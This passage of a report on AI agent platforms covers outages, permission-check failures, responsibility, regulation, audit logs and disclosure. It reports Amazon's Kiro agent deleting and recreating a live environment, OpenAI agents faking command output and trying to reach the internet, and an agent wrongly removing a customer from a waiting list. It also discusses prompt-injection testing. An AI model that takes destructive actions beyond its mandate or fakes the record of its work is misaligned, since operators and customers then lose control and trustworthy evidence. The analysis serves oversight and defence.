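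### Outages at the providers

A major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two copies of a program that updates network addresses. The slower copy checked at the start that its plan was current, but newer plans had replaced that plan by the time the copy wrote the address of DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. The faster copy then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB without an address.

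AWS restored the address in under three hours. The software that manages Amazon's servers then tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to slow down incoming work and restart the software. Servers already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new servers and containers until the following afternoon.

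Some of the usual security advice can make a platform more vulnerable to an outage like this one. A platform that starts a fresh sandbox for every job can't run new jobs if it can't launch sandboxes. Short-lived credentials depend on the service that issues them, and AWS's issuing service returned errors during the outage. Some machines in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't renew their expiring credentials. Redshift's automation tried to replace those machines but couldn't launch new ones, and some customers' systems remained unavailable into the next day. Expiring credentials are still worthwhile, but a platform should renew them well before they run out.

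For AI-built applications, the database host is often the critical service. On 12 February 2026, Supabase (2026) cut off every customer project in its Ohio region from the internet for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Its engineers had installed a monitoring service that accidentally switched on an Amazon security feature for blocking public access. A week of testing hadn't revealed the problem, because the test environment didn't use that region. Supabase had no automatic way to move a customer's database to another region. It has since restricted who can change such settings. It is also moving its internal services into separate accounts and adding connection checks from outside its network.

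The same evening, Lovable reported failing database queries in the United States and blamed an unnamed provider, according to IsDown (2026). The timing suggests the provider was Supabase. If so, Lovable customers' applications could have stopped working because of a company those customers had never dealt with.

Model providers have had many shorter outages. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 21 July some users couldn't log in for two short periods, although the models were working. On 23 November, errors affected many Claude models and Claude Code for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) records that users couldn't start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, which is more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in a year.

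A second model provider, like a second security control, helps only if it doesn't share a weak point with the first. ThousandEyes (2025) found that a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, affected both OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 November 2025. Outages with a shared cause overlap, so the total downtime may be less than the 44 hours calculated above.

Availability figures also don't show when a service is running but performing poorly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three unrelated product changes made Claude Code worse for different groups of users at different times. A platform can detect such a decline by regularly giving the agent the same test tasks and comparing the results.

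### Did Kiro cause an AWS outage?

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers had let Kiro deal with a problem, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. It was far smaller than the October outage, which had taken ChatGPT offline.

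Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon said any developer tool or manual action with the same permissions could have had the same result.

The Financial Times' article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, helps reconcile the accounts. Employees said AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

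Both sides therefore agree that the permissions were too broad. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If Kiro did, its decision and the access settings both contributed, and Amazon's phrase "not AI" is too strong. Amazon is right that narrower permissions could have prevented the damage whoever made the decision. But an engineer might have hesitated or asked a colleague before deleting a live environment. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, argues that Amazon gave Kiro a human's permissions without that safeguard.

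Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help with mistakes by both engineers and agents. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident was internal. Amazon hasn't published its full internal review, so outsiders can't tell how much Kiro's decision mattered.

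### When the permission check breaks

A permission check fails closed if its own breakdown blocks every action, and fails open if its breakdown lets actions through.

Google's cloud checks that every request is authorised and within usage limits. On 12 June 2025, a new policy with blank fields crashed the checking software around the world, and customers' requests failed. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers switched off the faulty part within 40 minutes. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs had no random delays and all contacted the same database at once.

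Google promised to redesign the software to fail open. This is sensible for a check on how many requests a customer has made, since the worst result is some extra use. It would be dangerous for a check on whether the caller may read a patient's records. The report doesn't distinguish between the two. In Xu's experiment, the system that failed open carried out all 100 actions whose authorisation was invalid, while those that failed closed carried out none. The simplest system that failed closed was as fast as the one that failed open.

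Failing closed can also lock out the people who need to make repairs. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 began when a file used to detect automated visitors grew too large and crashed the software that handles traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its login service for customers' private applications then turned away most people who weren't already logged in. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's own control panel either, because the login page's check for human visitors had stopped working.

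Cloudflare now tries to keep running on the last settings that worked. If it can't, each service fails open or closed, as chosen in advance. Cloudflare has also created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. This emergency access needs strict protection because attackers could use it too.

Using the last working settings is riskier for permissions than for traffic rules. If the practice dismisses a receptionist during an outage, an old copy of the permissions would still let that person in. The platform could use the old copy for a few minutes to show the opening hours or accept new bookings, but refuse to export or delete records until it can check current permissions again.

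A platform can't always detect that a check has broken. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account check if the check failed to respond. In October 2025 the check instead returned invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

Protection against attacks can also cause outages. On 23 July 2026, a provider's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. OpenAI (2026) explains that after services began to recover, the provider's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic disrupted them again.

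Record-keeping involves the same choice. Xu's full system did not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of what happened. When Xu deliberately caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The practice would probably accept that delay for a payment in return for a reliable record, but for an appointment reminder it may prefer to send the message and accept a gap in the log.

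## Who is responsible, and what evidence a platform can offer

If patients' data leaks from the physiotherapy practice's booking page, the owner and the platform may blame each other for the access rules, which the platform's agent wrote. Cloud computing companies usually use the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what runs on it. For example, a hosting company keeps its customers' systems separate, and each customer decides who may read its files.

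*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service for agents. Alibaba guarantees that the sandbox is isolated. Each session has its own virtual machine, which the service destroys afterwards, and by default the network blocks incoming connections and traffic between sessions. The customer is responsible for security inside the sandbox and for the agent that controls it from outside, including the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

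This division is clear about escapes, which are Alibaba's problem. It is less clear about prompt injection, because most customers rent their model from another company and can't retrain it. They can limit what a hijacked agent does, but for that they need controls from the platform, such as limits on outbound access. The model also has two parties where an agent often has three: the platform, the model's developer and the customer. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

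### An owner who accepted the defaults

Suppose the application builder gave the bookings table a rule that checks only for a login, and Ben has read about Ana's knee. The shared responsibility model makes access rules the customer's job, on the assumption that customers do their own share of the work. But here the provider's software did most of that share, and the owner didn't write the rule and couldn't have judged it.

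Official advice doesn't help this owner much. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies tell organisations to use only components that "the owner fully understands", and to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. Taken literally, this means the practice shouldn't have had an agent build a page that stores medical details. That is cautious advice for a clinic, but application builders are made largely for people who can't follow it.

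### The case for each side

The argument for holding the customer responsible is that the customer controls the data and decides whether to publish it. The practice chose to ask patients why they were coming, and the owner pressed "publish". Only the practice knows that the receptionist should see every booking and Ben only his own. The platform stores a clinic's bookings and a shop's product list in the same way, as rows in a table. Lovable relied on this argument when it disputed CVE-2025-48757.

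An app's owner may know who should see a booking but not be able to write the rule that enforces it. The platform could ask the owner, "May patients see each other's bookings?", write the rule from the answer, and test it with two invented patients. The owner would then be responsible for the answer and the platform for the rule.

The argument for provider responsibility is that the provider controls the defaults and can prevent the same error for everyone. Suppose 10,000 owners build booking pages and 10% of the pages end up with a bad access rule. Without help from the platform, all 10,000 owners have to learn about access rules to prevent 1,000 leaks. One change to the default could prevent most of those leaks. Base44's repair and the built-in security guidance that Deng and colleagues tested both worked this way.

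Platforms can reply that strict defaults break legitimate applications, and that a frustrated owner may respond by opening everything. Formal duties also bring compliance costs, which fall harder on smaller firms, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) analysis of comments sent to NIST. These are reasons to choose defaults carefully, but they don't justify leaving tables open, because an open default can expose a clinic's patient records, while a closed one means one extra question for a shop's owner.

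It seems fairest to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. The provider should be responsible for its defaults, the code its agent writes, and giving warnings that the owner can understand. The customer should be responsible for deciding what data to collect and who may see it, and for any protection they knowingly switch off. A company with its own engineers can take on more. The contract may assign legal liability differently, and data-protection law may place separate duties on the practice.

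### What governments advise

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators. It recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that developers build in logging from the start. People who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

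In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. It described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request, and then couldn't reverse the change. The practice's scheduling agent could easily do the same.

NIST's work on agents is still mostly at the draft stage. On 8 January 2026, it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Another NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is adapting NIST's catalogue of security controls, with separate versions for single agents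 and groups of agents. As of 20 October, the project had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December.

The most detailed US advice on incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to use the new term. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, to use infrastructure only once where possible, and to restrict network access to a strict list.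 They also advise operators to work with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after an incident.

The three agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident. On 8 May 2026, two months before the breach, one of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get online through the package server, which would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

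Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count as control incidents, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. The classification therefore depends on why the agent acted, which the operator may not know for days. Operators would do better to report the event before classifying it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which ASD's ACSC recommends. Designers can use the list to look for risks they have overlooked. It isn't law, and a vendor that has an answer for all ten risks hasn't shown that any of them work.

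### What EU law requires

Until recently, companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to report both actively exploited flaws and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

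If the maker of a coding tool learns at 9:00 on Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the company must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and an initial assessment by 9:00 on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the initial assessment.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these duties also cover older products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, but they must report what they learn. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

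The Act covers much less of the hosting business. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the European Commission's guidance counts an installed application as a product, but generally not one used only through a browser. So the Act probably covers a coding agent installed on laptops in the EU, but probably not an application builder that runs only in the browser, or the practice's booking page. A browser-based service is covered if it supports the function of a covered product, so a builder that also offers a phone app might have to report flaws in the app's servers. The guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

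The duty to report flaws also applies only once a malicious actor is exploiting them, so Pillar's demonstrations against coding tools would not have triggered that duty on their own. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA rather than to the public, so someone choosing a platform has to rely on other evidence.

### Evidence that an outsider can check

A platform can publish its boundaries and defaults, such as which parts of the agent run outside the sandbox, which network destinations code can reach, whether new applications are public, and how long backups last. Buyers can start with the security questions for AI vendors in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). Outsiders can compare the documentation with the platform's behaviour. Claude Cowork, for example, turned out to share more of a Mac's files than Anthropic had described.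 Documentation can't show that the settings still match it, since an update may change them by accident.

Patch times show how quickly a vendor patches known flaws, but not how many unknown flaws remain. A useful record gives the date each fix was released and the date the vendor adopted it, because some sandbox products had gone more than a year without updating their engines. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see which version it runs, so they depend on the vendor to publish these dates.

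An independent test can find problems the vendor missed, but the result applies only to the version and setup tested. The test report should therefore state who paid, what access the testers had, how long they worked and what they left out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of sandboxes, for example, left out hostile co-tenants.

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If testers make 100 independent attempts to hijack an agent and none works, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real attackers also adapt. ASD's ACSC warns that the results of current evaluations can change with slight differences in wording and only partly reflect real use.

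A certificate shows that an auditor checked certain things against a standard, within a stated scope. That scope may not include the sandbox. For example, a company can hold ISO 27001 certification, a common standard for managing information security, for its offices and staff accounts but not for the servers that run customers' agents. Buyers should read the scope before relying on the certificate. The practice could not learn from a data centre's certification whether Ben can read Ana's bookings.

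Certifying each component separately also misses problems that arise between components. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, made this point to NIST about agents that each follow the rules but cause harm together.

Incident reports show how a company responds under pressure. A good one gives the cause, the dates, the data at risk and the fix, so that customers can check whether the fix addresses the cause. But the company writes its own report and may leave out embarrassing details. The account of the July 2026 breach is more credible where Hugging Face's investigation supports OpenAI's. A lack of reported incidents, like a lack of published flaws, is only weak evidence that a platform is secure.

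### Logs that identify the agent

After something goes wrong, logs are the best evidence of who did what. Each entry should connect the action to an agent, a credential and an approval so that people can assign responsibility. If the practice's agent deletes the appointments table, for example, the log could look very different depending on how the agent logged in.

| | Agent uses the owner's login | Agent has its own identity |
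|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The owner | The booking agent, working for the owner |
| Credential | The owner's password | A token for the booking task, valid until 15:10 |
| Action | Deleted the appointments table at 15:00 | Deleted the appointments table at 15:00 |
| Approval | No record | The owner at 14:59, in reply to "Clean up unused tables?" |

In the first log, the owner appears to have deleted the table. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that when an agent uses a person's credentials, an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. The second log shows that the agent deleted the table, that its token was too broad for the task, and that the owner said yes to a misleading question. With that evidence, the platform would have trouble blaming only the owner.

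NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. It describes this as harder for consumers than for companies, because when a person shares a password with an agent, an outside service may be unable to tell the two apart. It concludes that the secure way to connect an agent must also be the easy way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the first stage of NIST's planned demonstration project to agents inside organisations, so the project doesn't cover consumers' agents yet.

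A log is useful only if the agent can't rewrite it. ASD's ACSC recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it. In February, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, so the agency doesn't consider the problem solved.

An established way to make changes to a log detectable is to store in each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the platform should regularly send the latest one to an outside party.

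Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false from the start, as with the command output that OpenAI's agents faked. So the database or credential broker that handles a request, rather than the agent, should write the entry.

Even an accurate log can't show whether the owner understood an approval prompt. According to NIST's article, approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. Recording the prompt's exact wording at least lets an investigator judge whether a reasonable person would have understood it. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" showed. Some tools also act outside what the platform monitors, so a missing log entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

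### How reports get lost

A researcher who finds a flaw often reports it through a bug-bounty firm, which screens reports for the vendor and passes on those that seem valid. The firm's staff follow the vendor's instructions about what counts as a flaw, and in 2026 outdated instructions led staff to close valid reports about Lovable. Vendors can keep their instructions current and have their own engineers recheck a sample of closed reports.

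A vendor may also confirm the behaviour but decline to treat it as a flaw, as happened with Pillar's report about Docker. Such disagreements are about responsibility, and a vendor that publishes its boundaries in advance lets researchers tell whether something has crossed them.

Researchers can also cause reports to fail, for example by leaving out the addresses of the affected applications, as Base44 and Lovable said Red Access did. Even a report that reaches the vendor may never reach the people at risk, because the owner of an AI-built application may have left no contact details or may not understand the message.

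Information can also get lost after a repair. Debian, for example, missed fixes that nobody had labelled as security fixes. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, which would help operators learn of problems but would not keep fixes from being missed later.

### Whether to publish the details

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it, as Lovable's quick repair in April 2026 showed. The details also let customers check whether they were exposed and help other developers avoid the same mistake. Keeping quiet about a flaw protects users less now that agents can find unannounced fixes in source code.

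The argument against publishing a working attack before the flaw is repaired is that it helps criminals more than customers. This is especially true for AI-built applications, whose owners may take months to correct their access rules or may never correct them. EU law makes some allowance for this risk. ENISA says that in exceptional circumstances, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries' teams.

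The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees on a date for publication, often 90 days later. The right delay depends on who has to fix the flaw. When a platform can fix it for all its customers at once, a few days may be enough. When thousands of owners each have to change a rule, the researcher could publish the cause and the number of affected applications early, and give the applications' addresses only to the platform.

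Once a platform has repaired a flaw, it has little reason to withhold the cause, the affected versions and the dates of exposure, though it can wait to publish a working attack until most users have updated. The physiotherapist probably won't read a catalogue of software flaws, so the platform should write to the practice and explain which records strangers could read, between which dates, and whether anyone did.
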